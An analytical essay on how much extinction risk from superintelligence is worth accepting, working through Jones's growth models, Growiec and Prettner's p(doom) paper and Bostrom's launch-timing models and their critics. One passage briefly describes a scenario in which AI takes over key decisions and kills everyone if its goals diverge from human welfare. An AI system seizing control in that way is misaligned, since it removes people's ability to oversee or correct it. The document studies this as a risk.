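The doubt is reasonable, but it changes the expected value less than one might think. Someone who is 99% sure that the risk will stay at 25%, and gives a 1% chance to the temporary danger, should value the reduction at about 10,400 lives. Nearly all of that value comes from the 1% chance, much as the possibility of a very low yearly risk dominated the average in the previous section. Thorstad's argument therefore works best for people who already distrust small probabilities. It also leaves larger reductions in risk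 looking very worthwhile, since cutting this century's risk by 0.1 percentage points is worth 40 million lives even if the risk stays at 25% permanently.

### Is AI risk a Pascal's mugging?

Pascal gave the mugger one chance in 10 quadrillion. The 2022 tournament's median estimates for extinction from AI are far higher, at 0.38% and 3%, or 38 and 300 times Buffon's threshold of 1 in 10,000. Bernoulli's threshold of 1 in 32 is above both medians, but anyone who adopted it would also see no point in insuring a house against fire. Of the forecasters cited here, only the tournament's most confident optimists, who put the risk at about one in a million, could ignore it under Buffon's rule.

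Yudkowsky objects to defending AI safety work by appeal to small probabilities. In *People neglect small probability events*, he says that the risk is not under 5%, and that "a small probability is still worth addressing" sounds like a defence of a weak argument. Readers who think 5% is too high can still agree that the disagreement should be about the evidence.

The case for reducing the risk doesn't depend on counting future generations either, since the eight million expected lives in Gowers's calculation are all those of people now alive. Gowers published the calculation after joining the advisory panel of the Mathematical AI Safety Institute. Jacob Tsimerman announced the institute in September 2026, after winning a Fields Medal and giving up mathematical research. A reduction of one in 1,000 is not tiny, though it is unclear whether mathematicians can achieve it.

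The probability that one person makes the difference is much smaller than the probability of catastrophe. If 1,000 mathematicians contributed equally to the reduction that Gowers describes, each would reduce the risk by one in a million, which is equivalent to about 8,000 expected lives. Greaves and MacAskill suggest that $1 billion of careful spending on AI safety would reduce the risk of an existential catastrophe by at least one in 100,000. If the effect is proportional to the amount spent, a $10,000 donation reduces it by one in 10 billion. For comparison, wearing a seat belt for a one-mile drive prevents a risk of about one in a billion. Greaves and MacAskill concede that probabilities may be "problematically small" for one donor even if they are not for society. The charity evaluator GiveWell raised a similar concern when it told the Singularity Institute, which worked on AI safety,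 that it would not support a project with an "infinitesimal probability of success" just because the stakes were high.

A donor's position still differs somewhat from Pascal's. Pascal's prize is almost impossible whether or not he pays, whereas extinction and survival both have substantial probabilities whatever the donor does, and the donation only moves a little probability from one to the other. A rule that ignores improbable outcomes therefore gives no reason to ignore the donation. According to a summary of *Tiny Probabilities and the Value of the Far Future*, Kosonen similarly argues that the case for giving priority to the far future still holds when small probabilities are discounted.

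The donor could instead ignore small *changes* in probability, but this leads to cyclic preferences, which violate transitivity. Tarsney proves the general result, which can be illustrated with 1,000 equally likely futures. Suppose each future scores 1,000, and someone will always accept a 1-in-1,000 chance of a loss, however large, in exchange for a sure gain of one point. They accept a trade that adds one point to every future but takes 1,000 from the first. They then accept the same trade with the 1,000 points taken from the second future, then the third, and so on. After 1,000 trades, each future has gained 1,000 points and lost 1,000, so the person is back where they started, even though they preferred each step to the one before.

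Ignoring very small probabilities also has worse effects when many donors do it. If 100,000 people each decided not to donate $10,000 because it would reduce the risk by only one in 10 billion, $1 billion would go unspent and the risk would stay one in 100,000 higher than it needed to be. Each of them might still have a better reason to hesitate, because work on AI safety could backfire, for example by helping companies to build dangerous systems sooner. Suppose a $10,000 donation has a 51% chance of reducing the risk by one in 10 billion and a 49% chance of increasing it by the same amount. With 10¹⁴ future lives at stake, the donation saves 200 lives on average, compared with 2.5 if the money is spent on malaria nets. If the chances are reversed, it leads to 200 deaths on average, and nobody can measure the effects of a donation precisely enough to tell which case applies.

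## How much extinction risk would faster economic growth justify?

Suppose humanity could gamble once on superintelligence, where success would let everyone consume ten times as much for the rest of their lives and failure would kill everyone. A model's risk cut-off is the highest probability of extinction at which the gamble is still worth taking under that model. For someone who cared only about expected consumption, the cut-off would be 90%, because a 10% chance of ten times as much averages out to what people already have.

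Hardly anyone would take that bet. Extra consumption matters less to people as they get richer, and being alive is worth far more to them than the goods they buy. To allow for both, Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, adds a constant, ū, to the CRRA utility function:

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1−γ)

When γ is 1, the formula is ū + log c, where c is consumption as a multiple of what the average American consumes today, and being dead scores 0. The constant ū makes no difference to a gamble over income, because it adds the same amount to every outcome. Surveys about jobs and pay, like the one that Kimball and colleagues analysed, therefore can't be used to estimate it. But ū determines how much better living is than dying, so Jones estimates it from what people pay to avoid death. If a statistical life is worth $10 million and a 40-year-old can expect 40 more years, each year is worth $250,000.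 The average American consumes about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth roughly six years of consumption. This makes today's utility 6, whatever the value of γ.

The table applies Jones's function to the tenfold gamble, which is an illustration and not one of Jones's own cases.

| γ | Utility function | Today | Ten times today's consumption | Ceiling | Risk cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
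| 1 | 6 + log c | 6 | 8.30 | none | 28% |
| 2 | 7 − 1/c | 6 | 6.90 | 7 | 13% |
| 3 | 6.5 − 1/(2c²) | 6 | 6.495 | 6.5 | 8% |

The cut-off is the possible gain divided by the sum of the possible gain and loss. When γ is 2, people could gain 0.9 points or lose 6, so the cut-off is 0.9/6.9, or 13%.

When γ = 2, utility rises steeply from zero at one-seventh of today's consumption to 6 at today's level, then levels off. Doubling consumption raises it to 6.5 and a hundredfold increase to 6.99, but it never reaches 7. No increase in consumption could therefore justify an extinction risk above one in seven, or 14%. When γ = 1, utility has no ceiling, so a hundredfold increase in consumption would justify a 43% risk and a millionfold increase a 70% risk.

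### Choosing when to stop

People may not have to take the whole gamble. In Jones's first model, which a journal published the next year in *The AI Dilemma* (2024), they can turn a dangerous AI on and later turn it off. While it is on, consumption grows at a rate g and there is a yearly probability δ that everyone dies. Once it is off, consumption stays where it is and the danger ends. To keep the mathematics simple, people choose the number of years, T, in advance, and then all the growth and all the risk arrive at once. Expected utility is proportional to

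e^(−δT) × u(e^(gT))

where the first factor is the chance of surviving and the second is the utility of the survivors.

Running the AI for slightly longer raises consumption by a fraction g, which is worth g × u′(c)c, where u′(c) is the marginal utility of consumption. It also risks losing everything, at a cost of δ × u(c). Both the benefit and the cost apply to the same people over the same future, so the size of the population and the discount rate cancel out. It is best to stop when the benefit equals the cost. If v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, the rule is

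v(c*) = g/δ, where v(c) = u(c)/(u′(c)c)

and c* is the level of consumption at which to stop.

Jones assumes that AI raises growth to 10% a year, five times the American average over the past 150 years, and that the yearly risk of extinction is 1%, a figure he describes as made up for the example. The ratio of growth to risk, g/δ, is then 10, so the AI should run until a year of life is worth ten years of consumption instead of today's six. With γ at 1, v(c) is 6 + log c, which reaches 10 when log c is 4 and people are about 55 times as rich as today. With γ at 2, v(c) is 7c − 1, which reaches 10 when they are 57% richer.

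| γ | Years of running AI | Final consumption | Chance of extinction | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% | 6.70 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times today's | 4% | 6.08 |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times today's | 2% | 6.04 |

Jones's best-known result, a one-in-three chance of extinction, is the total risk at the best stopping point. It can be mistaken for the cut-off, which is higher. If people with log utility had to choose between a 55-fold increase in consumption and no increase, they should accept a risk of up to 40%. The last column, which follows from Jones's formulas, shows how little they would gain from the 40 years. Their expected utility is 6 if they never turn the AI on, and only 12% higher under the best plan.

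At a yearly risk of 2%, g/δ is 5. A year of life is already worth 6 at the start, so nobody should turn the AI on, whatever their γ. The highest yearly risk that justifies starting is 10%/6, or about 1.7%, for all three curves. In this model, the decision to start depends on the value of life and the ratio of growth to risk, and γ affects only how long to run the AI.

A safer AI can also lead to a greater total risk, because people may choose to run it for longer. With log utility and a yearly extinction risk of 0.5%, they should run the AI for 140 years, by which time they would be more than a million times richer and would have faced a 50% chance of extinction. With γ at 2, they should stop after 11 years, at a total risk of about 5%. It is hard to believe that people who were already about a million times richer should accept much danger to become richer still, which counts against using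 log utility for such large changes.

### Permanently faster growth

The lecture slides *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Jones, 2025) present a one-time version of the choice, called the "Oppenheimer Question". If nothing goes wrong, AI permanently raises growth to 10% a year, but there is a single chance, at the start, that it kills everyone. The question is how high a risk is worth taking.

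Jones answers this with a second model, which adds up everyone's utility over time. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year. Welfare counts for 2% less each year, after allowing for births and deaths. The figures below are for the case where AI has no effect on ordinary mortality. They would be much higher if AI also lengthened lives.

| γ | Cut-off for 10% growth | Cut-off for infinite consumption |
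|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% |

The right-hand column assumes a "singularity", in which AI immediately makes consumption infinite. When γ is exactly 1, infinite consumption is infinitely good, so any risk short of certain extinction is worth taking. Jones calls this "unappealing" and notes that economists mostly use values above 1. In the 2025 slides, the cut-off for a γ of 2 or 3 is "2% or less", which is consistent with the 1.9% but well below the earlier 4.9%.

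At γ = 2, infinite consumption seems to justify surprisingly little risk, even for a utility function with a ceiling. The one-off gamble allowed a risk of up to 14%, but this model allows half as much because consumption grows even without AI. If consumption never grew, total welfare would be 6/0.02, or 300. It is 325 with 2% growth, about 342 with 10% growth, and 350 with infinite consumption. People who do without AI therefore still get half of the possible gain, without the danger. The highest acceptable risk is 1 − 325/342, or about 5%, for 10% growth and 1 − 325/350, or about 7%, for infinite consumption.

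Jones told SIEPR that 10% growth would be "just as good as a singularity". That is wrong for log utility but roughly right if γ is 2 or 3, because 10% growth then brings at least two-thirds of the extra welfare that infinite consumption would.

The case for building the dangerous system is also weaker if people could have growth without it. If weaker and safer AI could raise ordinary growth from 2% to 4%, the cut-off for γ = 2 would fall from 4.9% to 2.4%. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, a forum post that extends Jones's paper, found a similar effect in the model with the off switch. Jones assumed that growth stops when the AI is switched off. When Houlden let growth continue at 2% instead, the best running time for near-log utility fell from 37 years to 15, and to zero when the future was given more weight.

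Giving more weight to the future makes the γ = 2 planner stricter too. If the planner discounts future welfare by 0.55% a year instead of 2%, the highest extinction risk they would accept for infinite consumption falls from 7.1% to 3.1%, and it approaches zero as the discount rate does. With 2% annual growth, people would be 100 times richer in 230 years even without AI, and close to the ceiling on welfare. AI would get them there sooner, but to a patient planner that gain is small compared with the welfare that extinction would destroy.

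### A model that tolerates almost no risk

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, use a very similar utility function and reach much lower cut-offs. They compare two futures. In one, people keep control of the important decisions and consumption grows by 1.75% a year. In the other, AI takes over, perhaps because competition pushes companies and governments to hand it more and more decisions. They argue that an economy needs such a takeover to grow by 20% or 30% a year, because people would otherwise be too slow to keep up with the machines. After a takeover, everyone enjoys the growth if the AI's goals suit human welfare, and everyone dies immediately if they don't.

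With 30% growth and a 3% discount rate, Growiec and Prettner's table gives cut-offs of 45% for γ = 1, 0.28% for γ = 1.5 and about 0.001% for γ = 2. They write θ for γ and consider 1.5 the realistic value. One passage of the paper prints the middle figure as 0.0028%, but the table lists a probability of 0.0028, or 0.28%, and the paper's closing discussion agrees with the table.

Another result from Growiec and Prettner confirms the larger figure. They calculate that, with γ at 1.5, faster growth would be worth certain extinction if humanity first survived for at least 196 years. At a discount rate of 3%, everything after that date makes up about 0.28% of total welfare, so losing all of it for certain is as bad as a 0.28% chance of losing everything today. Few people who worry about extinction would call this planner cautious, since the planner who turns down a 0.3% risk now would agree to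 certain extinction in two centuries.

Suppose the AI starts with good goals that might later go wrong in a way nobody can correct, killing everyone after 50 years. With γ at 1.5, the planner also accepts a 1.2% chance of this, on top of a tiny immediate risk. If the yearly risk of extinction instead keeps rising as people get richer, the planner never goes ahead with the AI.

Lowering the discount rate from 3% to 0.2% can raise or lower the cut-off for immediate extinction, depending on γ. With log utility, it rises from 45% to 88%, because the benefits of faster growth keep increasing forever. With γ at 1.5, it falls from 0.28% to 0.08%, for the same reason as in Jones's model. Growiec and Prettner write that a more patient population would accept a higher risk, but their table shows this only for the lower values of γ.

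### Two prices for a year of life

Different growth and discount rates explain little of the gap between the two models. The last column of the next table combines Growiec and Prettner's rates with Jones's assumption that a year of life is worth six years of consumption.

| γ | Growiec and Prettner's cut-off | Value of a year of life it implies | Cut-off if a year of life is worth six years of consumption |
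|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 11 years of consumption | 59% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 430 years | 16% |
| 2 | 0.001% | 47,000 years | 8% |

Growiec and Prettner set the value of life indirectly, by giving life at a subsistence minimum the same utility as death, which is zero. For γ = 2 their utility function is 1 − 1/C, where C is consumption as a multiple of that minimum. They start consumption at today's level, C₀, and don't give a number for it, but it can be worked out from their results. At a 3% discount rate, total welfare is 33.33 − 21.05/C₀ without the takeover and 33.33 − 3.03/C₀ with a successful one, so the cut-off is about 0.54/C₀. For this to equal their 0.00115%, today's consumption has to be about 47,000 times the subsistence minimum. Their cut-offs for the other two values of γ imply the same number.

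For someone who consumes $40,000 a year, subsistence would then be less than a dollar a year. With this function, the value of a year of life, u(C)/(u′(C)C), equals C − 1, or about 47,000 years of consumption. That is $1.9 billion, compared with Jones's $250,000. No government or patient pays close to that much to extend a life by a year. The very low cut-offs result much more from this valuation than from realistic risk aversion.

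Jones's calibration has a weakness at low levels of consumption. For γ = 2, the two papers use the same utility curve except for its scale and the consumption level at which utility is zero. Growiec and Prettner set that level at one 47,000th of today's consumption, while Jones's value of life implies one-seventh, or about $5,700 a year. Taken literally, Jones's curve implies that anyone poorer than this would be better off dead, yet billions of people live on less and want to go on living. Jones fitted the function to average Americans, so it is unsuitable for estimating how much risk the world's poor would accept.

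With γ at 2, a single CRRA utility curve can't give both a believable value for an American's life and a believable subsistence level. Lower values of γ do better. If a year of life is worth six years of consumption, utility is zero at a consumption level of $2,500 for γ = 1.5 and about $100 for γ = 1. Alternatively, one could set subsistence at $1,000 and derive the value of life from that. Growiec and Prettner's cut-offs would then be about 10% for γ = 1.5 (35 times their published figure) and 1.4% for γ = 2 (more than 1,000 times their published figure).

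The value put on life therefore matters at least as much as γ. With the value of life held at six years, raising γ from 1 to 2 lowers the cut-off from 59% to 8%. Raising the value of life to 47,000 years while keeping γ at 2 then lowers it to 0.001%. Even doubling the value of a year of life to 12 years of consumption, in Jones's model with 10% growth, cuts the γ = 2 cut-off from 4.9% to 2.6%.

### Can everyday choices settle γ?

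Economists estimate γ from decisions about work, saving and insurance, and their estimates differ. Growiec and Prettner cite studies that support a value of about 1.5, and *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model*, a blog post that adapts Jones's formulas, gives the same figure. Most people's answers in the income survey implied a value above 3.8. In Jones's model of 10% growth, the cut-off is 10% for a γ of 1.5 and 1.1% for a γ of 3.8, so the difference between these estimates alone changes the cut-off by a factor of nine.

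Applying any of these values to superintelligence is also a large extrapolation. A 55-fold increase in consumption is far outside the range the income survey covered, and γ is assumed to stay constant only for mathematical convenience. γ also has to represent both dislike of gambles and how much less a rich generation benefits from extra consumption than a poor one, and a person's views on these could easily differ in strength. Growiec and Prettner acknowledge this and suggest a more general kind of utility function for future work.

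The ceiling on utility may also be too low. Houlden reports the economist Philip Trammell's objection that new products change what money can buy. No fortune could have bought antibiotics in 1800, so the best possible life was worse then than it is now. If superintelligence brought inventions that raised the γ = 2 ceiling by a tenth, from 7 to 7.7, the cut-off for the tenfold gamble would rise from 13% to 21%. We can't tell from data on how people spend their money today whether this would happen. Trammell's objection is probably the best argument that models with a ceiling undervalue the gains.

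Unequal gains, by contrast, lower the cut-off. If one person in ten gets 91 times as much consumption and everybody else gets nothing extra, consumption still rises tenfold on average. But with γ at 2, the cut-off falls from 13% to 1.6%, since most people would be risking their lives for no benefit. Jones's models leave this out because they have only an average consumer.

Risking everybody's life may also differ from risking one's own. Growiec and Prettner quote an evolutionary argument by the economists Arthur Robson and Larry Samuelson that people should be more averse to risks they all share. If each member of a family line independently runs a 10% risk of death, the line loses about a tenth of its members, whereas if they all share a single 10% risk, there is a 10% chance that the line ends. Evolution would favour people who take independent risks over people who take shared ones. This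 might explain why people find extinction especially frightening, though it does not show that they are right to.

### Is extinction just eight billion deaths?

Jones concedes that in the models, a 10% chance of extinction is equivalent to the certain death of 10% of the population. A selfish individual would see no difference, since both mean a one-in-ten chance of dying. Many people think the chance of extinction is far worse, because the other disaster would leave survivors to rebuild and have children.

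In a forum discussion of the working paper, *Chad Jones paper modeling AI and x risk vs growth*, one reader complained that the paper ignores the vast future that extinction would forfeit, including possible digital people, and so makes risky options look much too good. The complaint is partly right. Jones's second model includes future generations but discounts them so heavily that the distant future hardly counts. But AI would have to create the digital people, so counting them raises the potential gain from AI as well as the loss from extinction. Houlden shows that in the model with the off switch, population growth due to AI offsets the risk of extinction one for one. If running the AI adds 0.5% a year to the population, a yearly risk of 1% has the same effect on the decision as a risk of 0.5% would have without that growth.

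The cut-off formula shows roughly how much the objection could matter. In Jones's model with γ at 2 and 10% growth, the gain is about 17 and the loss 325. If extinction is ten times as bad as the deaths and lost welfare that the model already counts, the loss is 3,250 and the cut-off falls from 4.9% to about 0.5%. The 2022 tournament's medians of 0.38% for superforecasters and 3% for AI experts are both below 4.9%, but the experts' figure is six times the stricter cut-off. Those forecasts also include futures in which nobody builds superintelligence, so the risk from building it, which the models need, should be higher than either number.

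## How does the answer change if AI could lengthen lives?

Extra years of life can keep adding utility after extra consumption has almost stopped doing so. With γ at 2, unlimited wealth can raise the utility of an average American's year only from 6 to 7, whereas a second year as good as the first adds another 6. Jones says longer life is "in the same units" as extinction risk, because both change how many years people live. If superintelligence doubled everyone's remaining lifespan and changed nothing else, someone who valued all years equally would accept up to a 50% chance of immediate death.

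### Halving the death rate

Jones's cut-offs for 10% growth were low when AI had no effect on ordinary mortality. He also calculates them for an AI that cuts the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%, which raises life expectancy from 100 years to 200.

| γ | Cut-off with faster growth only | Cut-off with faster growth and half the mortality |
|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% |

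For the two cautious planners, nearly all of the increase comes from the longer lives. With γ at 2, Jones's formula gives a cut-off of about 26% when mortality halves, even if economic growth stays at its ordinary 2%. The figures stay below 50% because most of the extra years are far off and the model discounts future welfare.

If AI halves mortality as well as bringing infinite consumption, discounting the future less raises the γ = 2 cut-off from 30% to 91%. When AI brought only infinite consumption, the same change lowered the cut-off from 7.1% to 3.1%. Jones keeps the birth rate fixed, so fewer deaths permanently raise population growth by half a percentage point a year. This lowers the planner's effective discount rate on total welfare from 0.55% a year to 0.05%, so an endless future counts for as much as 2,000 years of the present, rather than about 180.

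Jones argues that the result doesn't depend on a growing population. If the same number of people are born each year and each lives twice as long, a planner who doesn't discount should accept a risk of up to 50%. That supports the general point, but 50% is far below 91%, and the difference comes from endless population growth, and so from people who don't exist yet.

### Surgery or Russian roulette?

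In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) takes a person-affecting view. He asks what would be best for everyone alive today and leaves out people not yet born.

Several writers, including Hunt and Yampolskiy in 2023, have compared building superintelligence to Russian roulette, in which a healthy player risks death for almost nothing. Bostrom thinks a better comparison is a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation. The operation could kill the patient, who will probably die within months without it. About 170,000 people die every day, and everyone now alive will die eventually unless medicine improves enormously. Bostrom expects that a superintelligence people could control would cure diseases and reverse ageing.

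His simplest model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left, which is roughly global life expectancy at birth (73) minus the median age (a little over 30). With it, Bostrom assumes that everyone's yearly risk of death falls permanently to that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07%. Life expectancy is then about 1,400 years. If x is the probability that the launch kills everyone, launching increases life expectancy when

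(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which means that x must be below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the cut-off would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%. It would rise to 67% if life after the launch were also twice as good.

The 97% figure is a first step, not a recommendation. The model shows only which choice gives the higher life expectancy. Bostrom told readers who debated the paper online that it would be highly misleading to call such a risk acceptable on this basis, because the model leaves out a great deal.

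### How long to wait

People could also launch later, after more research on safety. Waiting makes the launch less dangerous, but some people die in the meantime. In Bostrom's next model, the best time to launch is when the risk of catastrophe has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r)

where m₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch (2.5%, to match 40 years of remaining life), m₁ is the rate after it (0.07%), and r is the rate at which research reduces the risk. If the risk falls by a tenth each year, people should launch when it reaches about 19%. Another year of research would then remove nearly two percentage points of risk. But 2.5% of people would die during that year, each of whom had an 81% chance of a very long life, so the gain and the loss roughly cancel.

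Bostrom then adds three refinements, one at a time. The table gives the best delay when research cuts the risk by a tenth each year.

| Model | Risk now 5% | Risk now 20% | Risk now 50% | Risk now 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety progress only | none | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| With future years discounted at 3% | none | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| With life also twice as good after launch | none | none | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
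| With extra years also losing value | none | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

Discounting lengthens the delay because most of the 1,400 years lie far in the future. It has a much larger effect on the choice between launching now and never launching, where a 3% discount rate lowers the cut-off from 97% to 44%.

A better life after the launch justifies a shorter delay, but only up to a point. At a 3% discount rate and the same pace of research, even an infinitely good life would not justify an immediate launch if the risk were above 34%, because waiting a little would give people a better chance of living that life.

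The last row allows for a person's thousandth year mattering less to them than their fiftieth. Bostrom uses a CRRA function with a curvature of 0.26, based on health economists' surveys, so that utility is proportional to life-years to the power 0.74. **This 0.26 cannot be compared with Jones's γ of 2 or 3**, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses value within a year rather than how quickly extra years lose value within a life. Jones's models have no curvature over years of life, so one person could consistently have a γ of 2 for consumption and 0.26 for years.

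Applied to the simple case, this curve makes 1,400 years worth about 14 times as much as 40 years, rather than 35 times, and the cut-off falls from 97% to about 93%. The curve may not flatten enough for such large gains. Bostrom notes that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying at once. Someone with this curve would also refuse, but would accept if winning added a little over 60 years instead of 40. It seems unlikely that many people would take that bet. The surveys covered lifespans of ordinary length, and nobody has experience of much longer ones.

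Slower progress in reducing the risk doesn't always justify a longer delay. Suppose the risk starts at 50% and nobody discounts the future. If research cuts the risk by 1% a year, people should launch at once, because waiting would achieve too little. If research cuts it by a tenth a year, they should wait 9.4 years, and if it halves the risk each year, they should wait 3.9 years. Even at the best time to launch, the remaining risk can still be very high. In the full model behind the table's last row, it is about 21% for people who start with a risk of 50% or 80%.

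These delays are probably too short, because Bostrom assumes that people have a constant 2.5% chance of dying each year. That rate gives the right life expectancy, but most people die late in life, and only about 0.8% of the world's population dies each year (170,000 people a day). If the first model used 0.8%, people should wait until the risk falls to about 6%, not 19%. The correction is smaller for long delays, because the death rate among people now alive will rise as they age. But someone who starts at a 20% risk should apparently wait several years, rather than the eight months the first model gives. The 97% figure doesn't change, because it depends only on life expectancy.

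### A pause once the system exists

Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after developers have built a system that could become superintelligent and before they deploy it widely. Researchers can then study that system instead of weaker ones and use it to help with the research. He expects progress to slow later because they will solve the easiest problems first.

In his main example, the risk falls by 70% a year for about four months, 25% a year for the next year, 5% a year for five years and 2% a year after that. It roughly halves in the first 16 months. If such a system existed today, the best pause would be about four months for a starting risk of 5%, 1.3 years for 20% or 50%, and 6.3 years for 80%. At a starting risk of 50%, people would go ahead when the chance of extinction was still 26%.

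The same assumptions can make it worthwhile to reach the pause sooner, an approach Bostrom sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Suppose the system would normally take five years to build, with research cutting the risk by a tenth each year until then. If the risk today is 20% and people could somehow get the system immediately, they should take it, pause for 1.3 years and then launch it, 3.7 years before it would otherwise have existed.

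This advice depends on the burst of progress actually happening. Bostrom gives reasons to expect one, but the 70% and 25% are assumptions, and a system much more capable than its makers might be harder to study than a weak one. If the burst didn't come, hurrying would give up years of useful research for very little.

His last model treats the risk as unknown and equally likely to be any of seven values from 1% to 99%, which average 50%. The developers run a test each time research cuts the risk by another fifth, and the system fails with a probability equal to its current risk. A single pass therefore does little to distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% risk, but repeated failures show that the system is very dangerous.

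In the main example, testing lengthens the average delay from 3.9 years to 5.1 and lowers the average risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%. If research in the five-year stage is twice as fast, testing shortens the delay from 6.3 years to 4.2 and slightly raises the risk, from 15.4% to 16.9%. In both cases, testing raises expected utility by about 3% to 4%, because developers can launch the systems that pass early and hold back those that keep failing. This gain is modest, but Bostrom assumed that the tests were weak and infrequent. The gain disappears if competition or politics would force a launch whatever the results.

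No single date would suit everyone. With 3% discounting and a choice between launching and never launching, the cut-off is about 87% for someone who expects to live five more years and 34% for someone who expects to live 60. Bostrom adds that poor people have less to lose, so policies that prioritise the worst-off should favour an earlier launch. A government that tried to choose the date could also fail if, for example, development moved to less careful countries or a temporary pause became permanent. Bostrom concludes that his analysis "does not on its own imply" any particular policy.

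### Objections that change the numbers

Some objections concern the inputs to Bostrom's framework rather than the framework itself. The table applies several of them to his simple case, using his formulas. The combinations and probabilities are illustrative and do not come from Bostrom.

| Change to the simple case | Cut-off |
|---|---|
| None | 97% |
| Extra years gradually lose value | 93% |
| Only a 10% chance that superintelligence lengthens life | 77% |
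| Future years discounted at 3% | 44% |
| Other medicine brings the same lifespan in 20 years | 38% |
| Both a 10% chance of longer life and 3% discounting | 7% |

The most important input is the 1,400 years. Bostrom calls it conservative, because superintelligence might also prevent accidents or allow people to live on as software. But he assumes that a launch that doesn't kill everyone will give everyone a long life, and he gives no probability that it won't. Ageing might be harder to reverse than expected, or the treatment might reach only some people. On its own, this doubt has a moderate effect, since even a 10% chance of 1,400 years is worth a lot. Together with ordinary discounting, it lowers the cut-off to 7%, close to Jones's 4.9% for faster growth with a γ of 2.

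Medicine may slow ageing without superintelligence. One reader complained that Bostrom models safety research in great detail but never estimates how likely this is. The cut-off would be 38% if it were certain to happen in 20 years, because many people could wait for it, and 68% if there were a 50% chance of it.

Bostrom accepts that such a breakthrough would justify a longer wait. He calculates that if ordinary mortality fell to the level he expects from superintelligence, the best pause in his main example would rise from 6.3 years to 18 for a starting risk of 80%, and to 34 if the discount rate were also halved to 1.5%. He is less optimistic that the breakthrough will happen, and told readers that progress against ageing has been slow and that very few people sign up for cryonics, which preserves bodies after death in the hope of reviving them later. He thinks AI short of superintelligence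 might speed up medical progress, and counts this as another reason to pause late. That is a fair answer, but it is a better reason to include the probability of a breakthrough in the model than to omit it.

Other people doubt that longer lives are worth so much. On what Bostrom calls the "full cup" view, dying before about 70 is bad, but living much longer adds little. The total value of extra years is then limited, much as the value of consumption is when γ is above 1. If no life, however long, could be worth more than twice the 40 years that people already expect, the cut-off could never exceed 50%. Bostrom suspects that this view confuses old age with the illness and loneliness that now come with it. He cites a study in which more than two-thirds of hospital patients aged 80 and over would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. The study shows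 that old people value the time they have left, but not how much anyone would value living for hundreds of years.

The models also treat failure as instant death. Bostrom points out that an AI with the wrong goals might not kill everyone, so the highest tolerable chance of building one could be higher than the highest tolerable chance of extinction. Some readers replied that survivors could be worse off than the dead, for instance if a few people used the AI to dominate everyone else, which would lower the tolerable chance. Neither side estimated the size of these effects.

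### Objections to counting only the living

Other critics object to the framework itself because the models leave out future generations. Greaves and MacAskill's lower estimate of 10¹⁴ future lives amounts to 12,500 for each person now alive. Suppose these people would live for 73 years each, and superintelligence would change their number or lifespans only by causing extinction. If their years count as much as ours, the 97% cut-off falls to about 0.15%. If their years count a hundredth as much, it falls to 13%. These figures would rise again if superintelligence protected humanity from other dangers, because the future lives it saved would count in its favour.

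In the comments on Bostrom's forum post *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Jan Kulveit objected that the analysis is too narrow even for people who care only about the living, because living people want their children to be happy and the world not to end. Bostrom replied that people also love their parents, and that concern for the young favours waiting while concern for the old favours haste, so the two may roughly cancel. He said that the wish for humanity to survive belongs in a separate analysis of how to minimise existential risk, which he had planned but might never write.

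His first reply is reasonable. The second leaves out a preference that many living people have, and that a person-affecting view could include without counting anyone unborn. Another reader asked what politicians would think if everyone became infertile but lived happily until they died. Most would surely call it a catastrophe, even though it wouldn't shorten the life of anyone now alive.

The two sides also disagreed about how strong this concern is. Bostrom observed that governments spend much more on their present citizens than on distant generations, to whom they often leave large debts. One of his defenders cited falling birth rates and a survey by Schubert and colleagues in which people, when asked in the simplest way, did not rate extinction as uniquely bad. This is decent evidence that most people care much less about future generations than about themselves and their families. But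 it doesn't suggest that people don't care at all, and the 13% shows that even a little concern is enough to change the answer.

Bostrom says in a footnote that the probability of doom can stand for the expected share of the population that dies. One reader pointed out that, much as in Jones's models, a 97% chance that everyone dies is then exactly as bad as certain death for a random 97% of people, with the other 3% living for 1,400 years. Nearly everyone would find the second plan abhorrent, even though it leaves survivors who could have children. Bostrom answered that deliberately killing people may differ morally from allowing a technology to go ahead, and that some people object to such unequal outcomes even when everyone had the same chance. Those are good reasons to think the second plan is worse than the model implies, but they don't make the first plan any better.

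The mathematician Olle Häggström rejects both the framework and the decision to publish it. In *Full speed ahead!*, he says that if you asked ordinary people what risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 they would accept for a chance to live to 1,000, they would think the question was mad rather than answer 95%, 20% or even 1%. He also accuses Bostrom of a "motte-and-bailey" tactic, which means making a bold claim and retreating to a modest one when challenged. Bostrom can always say that he was only working out what one moral view implies, but Häggström still holds him responsible for publishing that work first and leaving future generations for later, when there may not be time.

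Bostrom told forum readers that he would not defend the person-affecting view as correct or as his own overall view. He thinks it deserves some weight alongside other views, and points out that much of his earlier work concentrated instead on future generations. He also conceded that people would probably quote the paper misleadingly.

Philosophers often study one view at a time, and the paper's subtitle, *Mundane Considerations for Existing People*, shows that it does so too. The rest of its wording is less careful. The abstract begins by stating unconditionally that superintelligence is like surgery and not like Russian roulette, and the conclusion repeats this. Many people will have seen the abstract, which the economics blog Marginal Revolution quoted when it introduced the paper in February in *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026).

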